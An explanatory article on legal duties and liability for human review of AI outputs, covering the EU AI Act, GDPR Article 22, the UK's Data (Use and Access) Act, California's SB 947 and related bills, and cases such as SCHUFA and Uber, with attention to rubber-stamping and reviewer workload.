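# Human review of AI outputs in deployment: legal duties, liability and the pressure of volume

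## What it means for a person to oversee an AI's output

Human review of AI outputs means having a person check what an AI system produces, before or after it affects somebody. The output may be a score, ranking, recommendation, text, image or piece of code. Laws, professional rules and commercial contracts in the European Union, the United Kingdom and the United States require such a check in many settings, including hiring, medicine, insurance and legal practice. They differ widely in what they accept as a check, when it must happen and who pays if the reviewer misses something.

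Suppose a software company builds a system that scores loan applications, and a bank buys it. The software company is the developer (the "provider" in the EU AI Act, the EU's general law on AI). The bank is the deployer because it uses the system in its own work. The system gives an applicant a low score and recommends refusal. A bank employee opens the file, looks at the score and presses "approve", which confirms the refusal. That employee is the reviewer, and the applicant is the affected person.

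That sequence doesn't show how much the employee did. They may have read the applicant's bank statements, noticed that the system had counted a closed account as a debt, and agreed with the refusal on other grounds. They may also have pressed the button four hundred times that afternoon without examining any of the cases. The log entry would be the same. Review is meaningful when the reviewer has the authority, information, competence and time to reach a different result. It is nominal, or rubber-stamping, when the reviewer approves without real examination. *LAAF* (2026), an accountability framework for applications built on language models, makes the same distinction between "substantive" and "ceremonial" review. It adds that the organisation must be willing to accept the consequences of an override. If a manager treats every override as a delay, the employee's authority is only formal.

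Some lenders leave the employee out altogether. HmbBfDI's *Zwischenbilanz 2025* (2025), an interim report from Hamburg's data protection authority, describes a financial company whose algorithm refused credit card applications from several customers with good credit, with no human involved. The customers demanded reasons, and the authority fined the company €492,000 for not explaining itself adequately. EU law permits fully automated decisions of this kind, but only under narrow conditions.

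### Before, during or after

Engineers and lawyers usually describe the reviewer's role with the metaphor of a loop. In the terms collected in *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025), a human "in the loop" takes part in the system's operating cycle, a human "on the loop" supervises and steps in when necessary, and a human "in command" decides at a high level what the system does. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, object that "in the loop" is too loose a term, covering both a person who labels training examples and a manager who could, in theory, override a hiring recommendation. They replace the metaphor with a causal test, in which the person is a "gate" if the output takes effect only if the person acts, and a "switch" if it takes effect even when the person does nothing.

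Under prior review, the bank's refusal letter does not go out until the reviewer acts, so a good reviewer can stop any error that shows in the file, including the first one. The reviewer will miss errors that do not show in the file. They may also miss a pattern, such as a system that refuses one neighbourhood too often, because someone reading single applications is unlikely to see it. Prior review also delays every output, including the correct ones.

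In live monitoring, an employee watches decisions as they go out and can halt the system. Baum and Laux consider this different in kind from prior review, although a well-known scale of automation levels puts "acts if the human approves" right next to "acts unless the human vetoes in time". The bank example shows why. If the reviewer goes to lunch, applicants wait under an approval rule, but under a veto rule the refusals go out. A monitor can contain a failure, such as a jump in refusals after a software update, but often too late for the first people affected. When a system's action takes effect faster than a person can react, as in a car's emergency braking, the monitor cannot intervene in time. Monitoring also depends on sustained attention, which *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes as decaying, drawing on research from the 1990s.

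Review on request begins only when the affected person objects. Draft guidance from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), gives the example of a bank whose system decides in real time whether to offer customers a higher credit limit. An employee looks at a case only if the customer challenges the decision. This arrangement takes the least reviewer time, because staff review only disputed cases, and it lets the customer supply facts that the system never had. Review can reverse a decision, but it can't give back a flat that went to another tenant while the applicant waited. It also doesn't help people who never learn that an automated system rejected them or who lack the energy to complain.

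Whether the output has already taken effect matters more than how much time has passed. A bank that holds its refusal letters overnight and checks them before posting is still doing prior review. If it instead audits the letters it sent last month, it can only improve future ones. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends combining the positions according to the stakes and keeping case-by-case approval for large sums or vulnerable people.

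### Duty, condition, remedy

The same ten minutes that an employee spends on a loan file can do quite different legal work.

Overseeing an AI's output may fulfil a legal duty. Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that people be able to oversee high-risk systems effectively. A deployer under such a rule is in breach if nobody can, even if every output is correct.

Human review may instead exempt a decision from a rule. The UK's restrictions on automated decisions apply only to significant decisions with "no meaningful human involvement". A deployer can therefore either accept the restrictions or add a reviewer, and may be tempted to add the cheapest reviewer who will count as meaningful involvement. *Humanwashing* (2026) argues that rules excluding systems in which a human plays a role reward organisations for claiming that a person is involved while leaving that person's role vague.

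There is some evidence that organisations' labels for their systems are unreliable. According to the ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), a draft impact assessment, only 1% of UK businesses handling digital personal data reported automated decision-making in 2024. Many organisations classify their systems as "decision support" instead, and the regulator infers that many systems keep some human involvement. The assessment also cites self-reported survey evidence that 84% of organisations using AI check automated outputs. Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision making mean* reports that the regulator spoke to 30 employers about recruitment and concluded that many employers using automated recruitment were likely relying on solely automated decisions without realising it. The interviews are better evidence than the survey, because a survey answer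 reveals little about who can change a result.

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers decisions "based solely on automated processing". Baum and Laux argue that, read literally, a perfunctory click could satisfy it, whereas Article 14 of the AI Act requires a person who is prepared and able to intervene. On their account, someone who must click "approve" on every file without real judgement is part of the process, not its overseer. The UK has closed part of that gap by including the word "meaningful" in its definition. The ICO's draft adds that the involvement must come before the decision applies to the person, and that occasional spot checks are not enough.

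Finally, human review may be a remedy that the affected person can demand after an automated decision. UK law moved towards this model on 5 February 2026, when it replaced a general prohibition that had narrow exceptions with a more permissive regime built on safeguards, as Erskine-Fox explains in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*. More decisions can now be issued without a reviewer, so people must rely more on their chance to contest them afterwards.

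### What American bills require of the reviewer

US legislators have worded requirements for human oversight in many ways. In *Co-opting or Centering the Human Worker in the Digital Age?*, a survey published in August, Khan (2026) found bills requiring "oversight", "review", "meaningful review", "affirmative review", "involvement" and "intervention", and sorted them into four groups.

Simple human review is the least demanding form of oversight. A Kentucky law on the public sector, for example, makes review depend on the level of risk or the use. Some bills only require a company to report whether a human takes part. Others drop the duty to disclose AI use once any human has reviewed the document, so even a cursory review becomes what Khan calls an "escape clause".

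Worker-in-command bills give the reviewer power over the system, typically a right to reject, modify or override its output. A California bill on critical infrastructure, SB 1011, would give workers "unimpeded authority" to override a model. An earlier version also barred performance metrics that might pressure workers into accepting the model's recommendations. The loss of that clause matters because workers can make little use of a right to override if their targets leave no room for it. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) makes the general case for rules like that clause, arguing that policymakers should regulate the whole system of human and machine, not just add a person to it.

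Bills on independent evaluation require the reviewer to gather evidence apart from the output. A Washington bill would stop schools from disciplining students based on a predictive score without an independent human investigation. Khan's other example, California's SB 947, has changed since August, when Khan described it as requiring reviewers to compile their own evidence about a worker. Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *CA Senate Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026* (2026) also used the phrase "independent verification", but the same office's later *Legislature Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026* (2026) omits the word "independent".

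The governor signed the bill on 30 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 July 2027. Under the final text, which GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026) reproduces, an employer that relies primarily on a system's output to discipline or dismiss someone must have a human corroborate the decision. The human may use the same data that produced the output, so a manager could check a productivity score against the activity log behind it, which would expose a miscalculation but not a faulty log. Still, an employer that cannot corroborate the output may not use it for the decision.

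The remaining group reserves whole tasks for people. An Illinois nursing bill lists work that AI may not perform, including nursing assessments, care plans and triage. A nurse would do these tasks from the start, so there would be no AI output to review.

Virginia's legislature considered three versions of a rule on AI in criminal justice in one session, and each implied different work for a judge. As introduced, the Virginia General Assembly's *House Bill No. 1642* (2025) required a qualified person to review and approve an AI recommendation before anyone used it, and to record the reasons for accepting, modifying or rejecting it. A committee substitute four days later dropped both requirements. It said that the recommendation could not be the sole basis of a decision and that a human had to make the final one. A judge could comply without examining the score, as long as something else also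 supported the decision. The enacted section, Code of Virginia's *Use of artificial intelligence-based tool* (2025), leaves the decision with the responsible official and forbids any decision "without the involvement of a human decision-maker". A judge who reads the score and signs the order appears to meet that requirement, and does not have to give written reasons for following the tool.

### Who bears the loss

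If the reviewer approves a harmful output, several legal rules determine who pays. One is negligence, which means causing harm by failing to take reasonable care. In *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, Htin explains negligence through the Learned Hand formula, which American courts often use. Under this formula, a party is negligent if it skips a precaution whose burden (B) is less than the probability of harm (P) multiplied by the size of the loss (L). Suppose a doctor's second look at a scan costs $20, and skipping it creates a one-in-a-thousand chance of a $100,000 loss. The expected loss is $100, which is more than the $20 cost, so the doctor would be negligent under the formula to skip the second look.

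Under strict product liability, a manufacturer must pay for harm from a defective product, however careful the manufacturer was. As an employer, the bank is liable for wrongs that its reviewer commits in the course of the job, even if the bank itself did nothing wrong. An indemnity is a contractual promise to cover another party's losses or legal costs. A developer may give one to a deployer or demand one from it.

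A liability shield is a rule that removes or reduces someone's legal responsibility for harm, sometimes on conditions. Htin cites a Texas law that protects developers who follow a recognised risk management framework. A California bill in Khan's survey, AB 2575, would protect healthcare workers when an AI system causes harm. The bill responds to a worry that the researcher Madeleine Elish named the "moral crumple zone", in which the person nearest the machine absorbs the blame for its failure. Shielding healthcare workers moves the loss towards the hospital and the developer, whereas a developer shield like the Texas one leaves it with the hospital and its workers.

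### The price of one more look

Whichever rule applies, a reviewer needs time for each item, while generating another item costs almost nothing. The problem is worst with AI agents, which carry out many steps on their own. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026), a position paper that draws on earlier research, argues that agents produce intermediate actions and outputs faster than their users can meaningfully review them. Users face repeated requests for permission until they stop paying close attention, a state known as "approval fatigue". Reviewers can tire in the same way when no agent is involved, for example when checking loan files. Even a fresh reviewer is prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite evidence against it.

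If the bank's applications double, its system can score the extra files at almost no extra cost. But reviewers need just as long to read each file properly, so the bank must either double their hours or let them spend half as long on each applicant.

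## Laws that require a person to be in charge before an output is acted on

Article 14 of the EU AI Act covers "high-risk" systems, which include AI used in hiring, credit scoring, education and medicine. The bank's loan-scoring system would fall under it. Most of the article binds the developer, whose work is largely done before the bank's employee opens a file. Article 26 sets out what the bank must do for that employee. Neither article applies yet, and after an amendment in July 2026, the earliest start date is December 2027.

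### What the developer has to build

The European Commission's web page *Article 14* gives the amended text, which begins by requiring the developer to build the system, including its interface, so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. Oversight is meant to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, including risks from reasonably foreseeable misuse. It matters most for the risks that remain after the developer has met the Act's other requirements, so a developer can't rely on reviewers to make up for a bad model.

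The developer can build an oversight measure into the product, for example by making the loan system hold back a refusal until an employee has opened the applicant's bank statements. It can also specify a measure for the deployer to carry out, such as re-examining a sample of refusals every week. It may have to do both, and the measures must be commensurate with the system's risks, autonomy and context of use.

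Whoever oversees the system must be able to do five things, "as appropriate and proportionate". For the bank employee they would look roughly like this:

- Understand what the system can and cannot do, well enough to monitor it and notice anomalies. The employee should know, for instance, if it scores self-employed applicants badly.
- Stay aware of automation bias. A developer can warn about it and design against it, but can't guarantee anyone's state of mind.
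- Interpret the output correctly. A score of 62 might be a probability of default or a rank among this month's applicants.
- Decide "in any particular situation" not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output.
- Intervene in the system's operation, or halt it in a safe state with a stop button or something similar.

Remote biometric identification, such as matching faces on camera against a database, has a stricter rule. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. For example, if a stadium's cameras match a visitor to a list of banned supporters, the stadium can't turn the visitor away because of the match until two people have each checked it. Recital 73 (recitals are the explanatory preamble to an EU law), which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces,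 allows the two to come from the same organisation or different ones. One of them may be the person operating the system, so the rule may add only one person in practice. If both look at the same poor image beside the same high match score, they may well make the same mistake.

The two-person rule does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if it is disproportionate under EU or national law. This exception can remove the second check where a false match could lead to arrest or deportation. The rest of Article 14 still applies. With some exceptions, police who search recorded footage for a particular person also need authorisation beforehand or within 48 hours, according to the summary in the European Commission's *Article 26*.

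### What the deployer owes the overseer

Article 26 requires the bank to use the system according to the developer's instructions and to assign oversight to people who have "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". An employee who understands credit but has never learned how the scoring works lacks training, and one who needs a manager's signature for every override arguably lacks authority. "Support" is the vaguest of the four terms and may be the most useful to an overworked reviewer, since it could cover a specialist to consult, a second screen or enough time to do the work.

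*EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, an article from the IAPP, a professional association for privacy and AI governance, quotes practitioners who warned against relying on human oversight to catch every problem. Oversight works only if the overseer knows enough to tell when something is wrong. The article adds that if a system causes harm, how closely people followed the instructions will matter.

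The July amendment relaxed a related duty in Article 4, which had required every developer and deployer to ensure that staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy. Developers and deployers now only have to take measures to support the development of that literacy, because lawmakers judged the old duty too heavy for smaller firms. The training requirement for overseers in Article 26 still applies. The bank therefore has some leeway in training a colleague who drafts emails with a chatbot, but must still ensure that the employee who oversees loan decisions is trained.

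### Does someone have to read every output?

For most systems, Article 14 does not require a person to approve each output before it takes effect.

The article requires that people *can* effectively oversee the system. The abilities it lists include monitoring, intervening and pressing stop, which would be odd to emphasise if nothing could happen without approval. Its warning about automation bias applies "in particular" to systems that give people information or recommendations for their decisions, which implies that the article also covers systems that do more than recommend. Recital 73 refers to helping the overseer decide "if, when and how to intervene". The two-person rule is the only place in the article where the deployer may take no action until someone has verified the output, and it applies to a single kind of system. Lawmakers therefore knew how to require prior review but did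 not require it for other systems.

The bank may still need a person to review refusals before they take effect. If refusals do serious harm and no weaker measure would catch the errors, case-by-case approval may be the only measure commensurate with the risk. If the developer's instructions require a person to approve every refusal, Article 26 obliges the bank to follow them. Other laws, including the GDPR's rules on solely automated decisions, can also require a person's involvement.

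Official guidance may make the duty clearer. The amended Act provides for Commission guidelines on applying Articles 8 to 15, 25 and 26, which would cover both oversight articles. Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA, has a paragraph-by-paragraph guideline on Article 14. Until a court rules, though, the best evidence is the wording of the Act, which favours a duty to make oversight possible and effective over a duty to read every output.

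Inspectors still need a way to test whether oversight is "effective". *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025), a position paper, describes tests ranging from simple checklists to resource-intensive experiments on whether oversight works. An inspector with a checklist would confirm that the loan system has an override button and that the employee attended a course, but the bank could pass this check even if the employee missed most of the system's errors. An experiment might slip fifty wrongly scored applications into the queue and count how many the employee caught.

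### Dates, older systems and fines

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, set the new dates. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, three days after publication, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The regulation's preamble attributes the delay to late technical standards and late preparations by national authorities. Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in its Annex III, such as employment, education and credit assessment. They will apply from 2 August 2028 to high-risk AI in products already covered by certain EU safety laws, such as medical devices.

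Systems already on the market by the relevant date will fall under the Act only if their design changes significantly afterwards. If the bank starts using its scoring system in November 2027 and nobody significantly alters the design, the bank may never have to meet Article 26 for it. Developers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for use by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design doesn't change. The exemption for existing systems gives private deployers a reason to buy early and then leave the system alone. It could even discourage a significant redesign that would help reviewers.

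Member states set the penalties, which may include warnings and non-monetary measures as well as fines. The Act caps fines for breaches of developers' and deployers' duties at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized firms the lower figure applies, and the amendment extended this to "small mid-caps", companies that have just outgrown that category. The Commission's AI Office will police some systems instead of national authorities, mainly those that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. The Office can impose payments of up to 5% of average daily income or turnover for each day of delay in complying with its orders.

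### California's duty to corroborate

California's SB 947 will apply sooner, from 1 July 2027. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed an earlier, broader bill in 2025 that also covered hiring and promotion. HR Dive reported that he objected to its "unfocused notification requirements" for businesses using "even the most innocuous tools". The new law requires human review only for discipline and dismissal. It also bars some uses of automated systems, such as inferring an employee's protected status, or predicting that workers will exercise their legal rights and acting against them for it.

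Under the review rule, an employer may not rely *solely* on an automated system to discipline or dismiss someone. No other US state has such a ban, according to *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026). An employer that relies *primarily* on an output must have a person corroborate the decision. According to the text that GovBuddy reproduces, that person may use supervisors' evaluations, personnel files, the employee's work, peer reviews and witness interviews in addition to the data behind the output.

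Suppose a parcel company's system recommends dismissing a driver because she made 25% fewer deliveries than colleagues on similar routes. Her supervisor can't just forward the recommendation to the personnel department. The supervisor compares the delivery log with her file and finds that she spent three weeks training a new driver, which the system counted as ordinary shifts. The output is therefore misleading, and the company may not use it to dismiss her. It could still dismiss her on other evidence, such as a record of damaged parcels, if that evidence is sufficient without the system's output.

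If the log and the file support the score, the company can go ahead with the dismissal. When it tells her of the decision, it must also give her a separate notice in plain language. The notice must disclose that the company relied primarily on the system and that a person reviewed the decision and corroborated the output. It must also name someone she can contact and state that the company may not retaliate against her for using her rights. She can ask for a description of her data that the system used.

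The value of a supervisor's review depends largely on what the supervisor checks the score against. Johnson (2026) interviewed Nicolle Pillion, who answers patients' calls at the health company Kaiser Permanente, for *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded*. Pillion's hoarse voice has caused her trouble with software that scores her empathy. A supervisor who checked such a score only against the software's own measurements of her voice would probably confirm it, but one who listened to what she told the patients might not.

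The law defines neither "solely" nor "primarily", so an employer may argue that the score was one factor among many and that nobody had to corroborate anything. The drafters partly addressed this by shifting the burden of proof. Once someone has shown that the employer used a system for the decision, the employer must prove either that it did not rely primarily on the system or that it complied with the law. This shift may help workers more than the duty itself, because the employer holds the records. However, the burden-shifting clause refers to a "disciplinary or deactivation decision" and leaves out termination, which could invite an argument over whether it covers dismissals.

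The stray word "deactivation" is left over from a stronger version of the bill. At a hearing transcribed by CalMatters, the bill's sponsor, Senator Jerry McNerney, described a rule requiring human review whenever a system "assists" in discipline, termination or deactivation, meaning the removal of a gig worker's account. After a committee vote on 30 June, the *Bill Tracker* of the California Hospital Association, which opposed the bill, still listed an independent investigation as part of it. Successive versions in the CalMatters bill database show that lawmakers also dropped gig workers' deactivations from the bill, replaced a copy of twelve months of data with a description, and removed workers' right to sue for damages themselves.

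The state's Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors now enforce the law. The civil penalty is $500 per violation, but a court can also award punitive damages and legal fees, and order the employer to stop. A company that skipped corroboration for 200 dismissals would face $100,000 in penalties if each dismissal counted as one violation. A union can waive the law in a collective agreement if the waiver is explicit and the agreement includes its own protections for workers against algorithmic management.

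### The right to overrule the system

SB 947 protects the person the output is about. Other California bills concerned workers who use the output and disagree with it, and most of those bills failed.

The bill that passed, AB 1979, requires health facilities to take reasonable steps to preserve clinicians' independent professional judgment when decision-support software informs care. It also bars AI from independently performing work that the law reserves for licensed staff. Governor Newsom signed it (Nonalgorithmic, *California kept clinical judgment in the law*, 2026).

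California's AB 2575 would have protected clinicians who used their own judgment about whether to follow an AI output. An April version, summarised in an analysis for the California Legislature, would have banned employers from retaliating against a worker solely for overriding an output or relying on one. The later text, in the CalMatters database, would also have given staff the right to ask which systems their hospital used and how those systems generated their outputs. Another clause would have stopped developers and hospitals from avoiding liability by arguing that a clinician had failed to override the output.

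Newsom vetoed AB 2575 on 30 September 2026, objecting that it would make the Labor Commissioner decide questions of clinical standards outside that office's expertise. The objection is serious, because if a hospital disciplines a nurse for ignoring a sepsis alert, somebody has to decide whether it punished her for disagreeing with the software or for giving poor care. A bill that sent such disputes to a clinical body might have met the objection. For now, the nurse has the hospital's general duty under AB 1979 and whatever protection older law gives her. Nonalgorithmic points out that leaving judgment with clinicians doesn't settle what happens when they resist a system that their institution has bought and encouraged everyone to use.

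On the same day, Newsom vetoed SB 903, a bill on AI in mental health care that would have required licensed professionals to review and approve certain uses of AI, including therapeutic decisions, triage and screening. He objected, among other things, to requiring direct approval of routine screening results. Having a professional approve every routine output is expensive, and the expense probably counted against the bill.

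SB 1011, on electricity and gas utilities, went furthest in describing reviewers' working conditions. The version before May required the state's utilities regulator to make sure that reviewers had relevant expertise and enough information, time and access to data to evaluate an output. Reviewers had to be able to reject or modify it "without adverse consequence". The bill also prohibited any "workflow design, performance metric, or operational pressure" that made rejection functionally impractical. A grid engineer with a target of sixty approvals an hour could have argued that the target broke this rule.

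GovBuddy's *SB 1011* (2026) shows that an amendment of 18 May deleted all of those conditions, including the "unimpeded authority" that Khan's survey still lists as part of the bill. The amended text kept a duty to maintain enough staff for meaningful review, with the regulator to set the level. McNerney, who also sponsored this bill, had it moved to the inactive file ten days after the amendment. It was still there in mid-July, and it appears to have died because the two-year session has ended.

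### Powers without hours

Critics can fairly object that these laws regulate what reviewers may do but seldom limit their workload. The bank employee may have the training, authority and override button that the AI Act requires and still have four hundred files to finish by five o'clock. SB 947 requires corroboration but sets no minimum time for it. AB 1979 protects a doctor's judgment without limiting the number of alerts the doctor must judge. Article 26(3) of the AI Act preserves "the deployer's freedom to organise its own resources and activities", which seems to let the bank assign as few reviewers as it likes.

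The best reply is in the rest of that sentence, which grants the freedom "for the purpose of implementing the human oversight measures indicated by the provider". The bank may therefore choose how to staff those measures, but may not staff them so thinly that they fail. A reviewer with nine seconds per file doesn't have the "necessary support", and a system that nobody has time to examine isn't under effective oversight. Broad wording also has an advantage over a fixed number of minutes, because thirty seconds may be enough for a duplicate invoice but far too little for a dismissal, and any figure lawmakers set in 2024 would have become outdated.

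As a reading of the Act, I find little to fault in this reply.

In practice, each deployer decides for itself what caseload is manageable until a regulator treats an impossible one as a breach. An inspector who works from a checklist may never ask how many files the employee handled. The developer could state a maximum caseload in its instructions, which would bind the deployer, but one that sells its product as a way to save labour has little reason to do so.

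Lawmakers can regulate the pace of work directly. California already limits the quotas that warehouse employers may impose, according to a state Senate committee's analysis of SB 947. Under the staffing duty in SB 1011, a regulator would instead have decided in advance how many reviewers a utility needed, so reviewers would not have had to prove afterwards that they had no time to review the output.

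## Laws that apply only when no person really decides

The AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems for human oversight and deployers to assign competent people to oversee them. Several other rules, by contrast, restrict a decision only if a machine makes it alone, which gives deployers a reason to add the cheapest reviewer that meets the legal standard.

Suppose the bank handles 10,000 loan applications a month and pays its reviewers €30 an hour. If it leaves the decisions to its system, the law requires it to explain refusals and have staff reconsider disputed cases, which we can assume costs €30,000 a month. Reviewing every file for ten minutes would cost €50,000, while spending nine seconds on each and clicking a button would cost €750. If the click counts as human involvement, the bank can pay €750 and skip the explanations and appeals. If only the ten-minute review counts,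 the bank's cheapest lawful choice is to admit that its decisions are automated and pay the €30,000.

A strict test of human involvement may lead deployers to automate decisions openly rather than have people read more files. Applicants would then at least keep rights they would have lost under a nominal review.

### Article 22 and the score that decides

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way, as a refused loan does but a film recommendation doesn't. The EU Court of Justice reads the right as a prohibition, so it protects people even if they never invoke it. Privacy Track's glossary entry *Automated Individual Decision-Making* lists three exceptions: the decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly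 consented. A bank that relies on the contract or consent exception must still let applicants state their case, contest the result and have a person step in.

Read literally, Article 22 does not cover a decision if any employee handles the file. The Court of Justice rejected one version of that argument in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit bureau. A lender had refused someone a loan after SCHUFA supplied a poor score. When the applicant asked how the score was calculated, SCHUFA outlined its method and called the rest a trade secret. It also argued that the lender had made the decision, since SCHUFA had only supplied the score.

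The Court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, lenders refused almost every consumer loan application when the applicant had a poor score. The judges worried about a gap in protection if only the lender counted as the decision-maker. SCHUFA would then owe the applicant no explanation, and the lender couldn't give one because it didn't know how the score worked.

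Having a lender's employee make the final decision therefore doesn't necessarily take the score outside Article 22. But the Court didn't say how heavily a lender must rely on a score to "draw strongly" on it. A lender that refuses 98% of low scorers almost certainly does, while one that reads bank statements and refuses 60% has a decent argument that it doesn't. Lenders in between have to guess. The ruling also puts duties on a scoring company that can't see how its customers use its scores, so the company has a reason to make customers promise not to rely on the scores too heavily.

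### What the Amsterdam judges wanted to see

The SCHUFA case depended on how much weight an output carried. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal had looked more closely at the reviewers in April 2023, when it ruled on claims by drivers for the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola.

Uber deactivated several drivers' accounts for alleged fraud and said a specialist team had reviewed the cases first. The court found that Uber had not shown that the team's role was much more than symbolic. Uber had provided too little information about the employees' qualifications and knowledge, and nobody on the team had spoken to the drivers. In the Ola case, the court treated the company's fraud probability scores as automated decisions, which entitled drivers to learn about the logic behind them.

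The judges expected the company to show that a competent person had learned something about the case beyond the system's flag and could have changed the outcome. In guidelines adopted in 2018, the EU's data protection authorities similarly called for a reviewer who has the authority and competence to change the decision and who considers all the relevant data. Neither the court nor the authorities set a minimum time per case, but a reviewer who has to hear the driver's side needs more than nine seconds.

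A later case, against Uber, was simpler because the regulator found no human reviewer at all. In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined the company €824,990,000, after complaints from 171 French drivers about events between 2018 and 2022. Uber's system had suspended accounts over suspected fraud or low customer ratings, and closed some permanently when the ratings stayed low. The French regulator, CNIL, worked on the case, and its notice *Automated decisions* (2026) reports that the Dutch authority found a "complete absence of human intervention". Even a temporary suspension counted as a significant effect, because a blocked driver earns nothing through the app. The violations have stopped and Uber has appealed, according to *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, a summary from the EDPB, the board that brings together the EU's data protection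 authorities.

Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026) quotes Monique Verdier, the Dutch authority's deputy chair, as saying that a human should have reviewed these decisions first. That is slightly too strong as a general statement of Article 22, because a company that meets one of the exceptions may decide automatically and offer a review afterwards. But a fine of this size gives other platforms a strong reason to involve a person in the decision, whether or not that person really decides.

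Uber has apparently done so. *Meaningful Human Involvement Is Not A Rubber Stamp* (Hennis, 2026), an article from a training company, reports Uber's reply that people now take part in these decisions and that drivers can challenge them. Hennis suggests that a reviewer should see why the system flagged a particular person, have time to disagree, and overrule the system often enough to show that they really can. An auditor can count overrides, but a low override rate may also mean that the system is usually right.

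Hennis also argues, correctly, that a deployer can't contract out of Article 22 by pointing to its supplier, since the duty applies to whoever decides about the person. But after the SCHUFA ruling, the supplier of a score may also be deciding about the person, so both companies may have duties.

The EU has not amended Article 22. In 2025 the European Commission proposed changes that would have let a company treat automation as necessary for a contract even if a person could have taken the decision. The proposal was part of a second "digital omnibus", separate from the one that delayed the AI Act. In March, EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, found in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) that a draft compromise among the member states appeared to drop the changes to Article 22. On 21 October the Council of the EU announced the member states' agreed position in *Digital rulebook*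 (2026). The Council must still negotiate with the European Parliament, as White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*, so the wording could change.

### A lighter rule in the UK

Part 5 (*Data protection and privacy*) of the UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the old Article 22 with four articles. One of them, Article 22A, contains the test of "no meaningful human involvement". Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached by profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate or predict something about a person. If a loan refusal rests almost entirely on a predicted risk of default, that counts against the bank's claim that an employee decided.

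Article 22B still largely bans solely automated decisions that use especially sensitive data, such as health records, with exceptions based on explicit consent, contract or legal authority. Article 22C requires safeguards for every significant automated decision. The deployer must give people information about the decision, let them make representations, provide human intervention on request, and let them contest the result. Article 22D lets ministers make regulations on what counts as meaningful human involvement.

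For decisions based on ordinary data, these changes reduced what the bank gains by pretending that a person decided, because those decisions no longer have to fit one of three narrow exceptions. The bank still avoids having to provide the safeguards if it can show meaningful involvement. The gain is largest for sensitive data, where a person's involvement can lift a near-ban, so regulators would do well to look for nominal reviewers there first.

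Ministers could use their power to loosen or tighten the test. Computer Weekly's *Regulating automated decision making in the Data Use and Access Bill*, written before the Act passed, warned that a government could use the power to waive restrictions on technologies that a person in the loop can't influence in practice. A minister could also declare that bulk approvals never count.

For now, deployers have mainly the regulator's guidance, and its current version is still a draft. Inside Privacy, a law firm's blog, reports that under the draft a reviewer's involvement must be active and not tokenistic, that reviewers need training, and that a person who only designed the system doesn't count. Without that last rule, a deployer could argue that no decision is solely automated, because every system has a human designer. Data Protection Report (2019) describes a similar warning the regulator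 gave that year, that decisions may count as solely automated if reviewers routinely agree with a system and cannot demonstrate that they genuinely assessed its outputs. This test is better than an override rate alone, because a reviewer who examined the files and found the system right can still pass it.

ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026) says the guidance will inform a statutory code of practice. The Information Commission took over the regulator's work on 30 September, according to DCMS's *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator* (2026). In mid-November, ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still described the guidance on AI and automated decisions as "forthcoming". Employers who call their recruitment tools "decision support" therefore have no final guidance to check that label against. If the label is wrong, their applicants have had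 neither a real reviewer nor the safeguards that apply to automated decisions.

A bank that promises a careful review on request has not shown that anyone was involved in the original refusal. LOTI's *Humans in the lead* (2026), a guide for London's local authorities, treats involvement in the original decision and review on request as separate roles of human review.

### Public bodies have to ask questions anyway

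British public authorities must also take reasonable steps to acquire the relevant information before deciding, and they can't avoid this duty by adding a reviewer. Lawyers call it the *Tameside* duty, after a 1970s case between the education secretary and a local council. *Judicial Review of Public Data Gaps* describes it as a long-recognised part of public law.

Suppose a council uses a vulnerability score to rank families for housing. A housing officer reads each file, so Article 22A may not apply. But if nobody at the council knows whether the score uses current medical records, a family could argue that the council failed to inform itself properly. Browne Jacobson, a law firm that advises local authorities, similarly argues that an authority may struggle to defend a decision if it can't explain where its key data came from or how good they are.

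The duty has weaknesses. It doesn't bind a private bank, and judges usually let the authority decide how far to inquire, unless no reasonable authority would have stopped where it did. The family also has to bring a claim, which is hard if they don't know a score exists. Sales (2025), a Supreme Court judge, gave a lecture on where judicial review is suited to scrutinising automated decisions and where it is not yet.

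Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights addressed the wider problem in September 2026 in its report *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI*. The report lists the limits of human oversight, poor transparency and the lack of an effective remedy among the problems with existing protections. It also found that AI systems are often so opaque that nobody can tell why they produced a given result. A reviewer can then check a score against other evidence but can't check the reasoning behind it.

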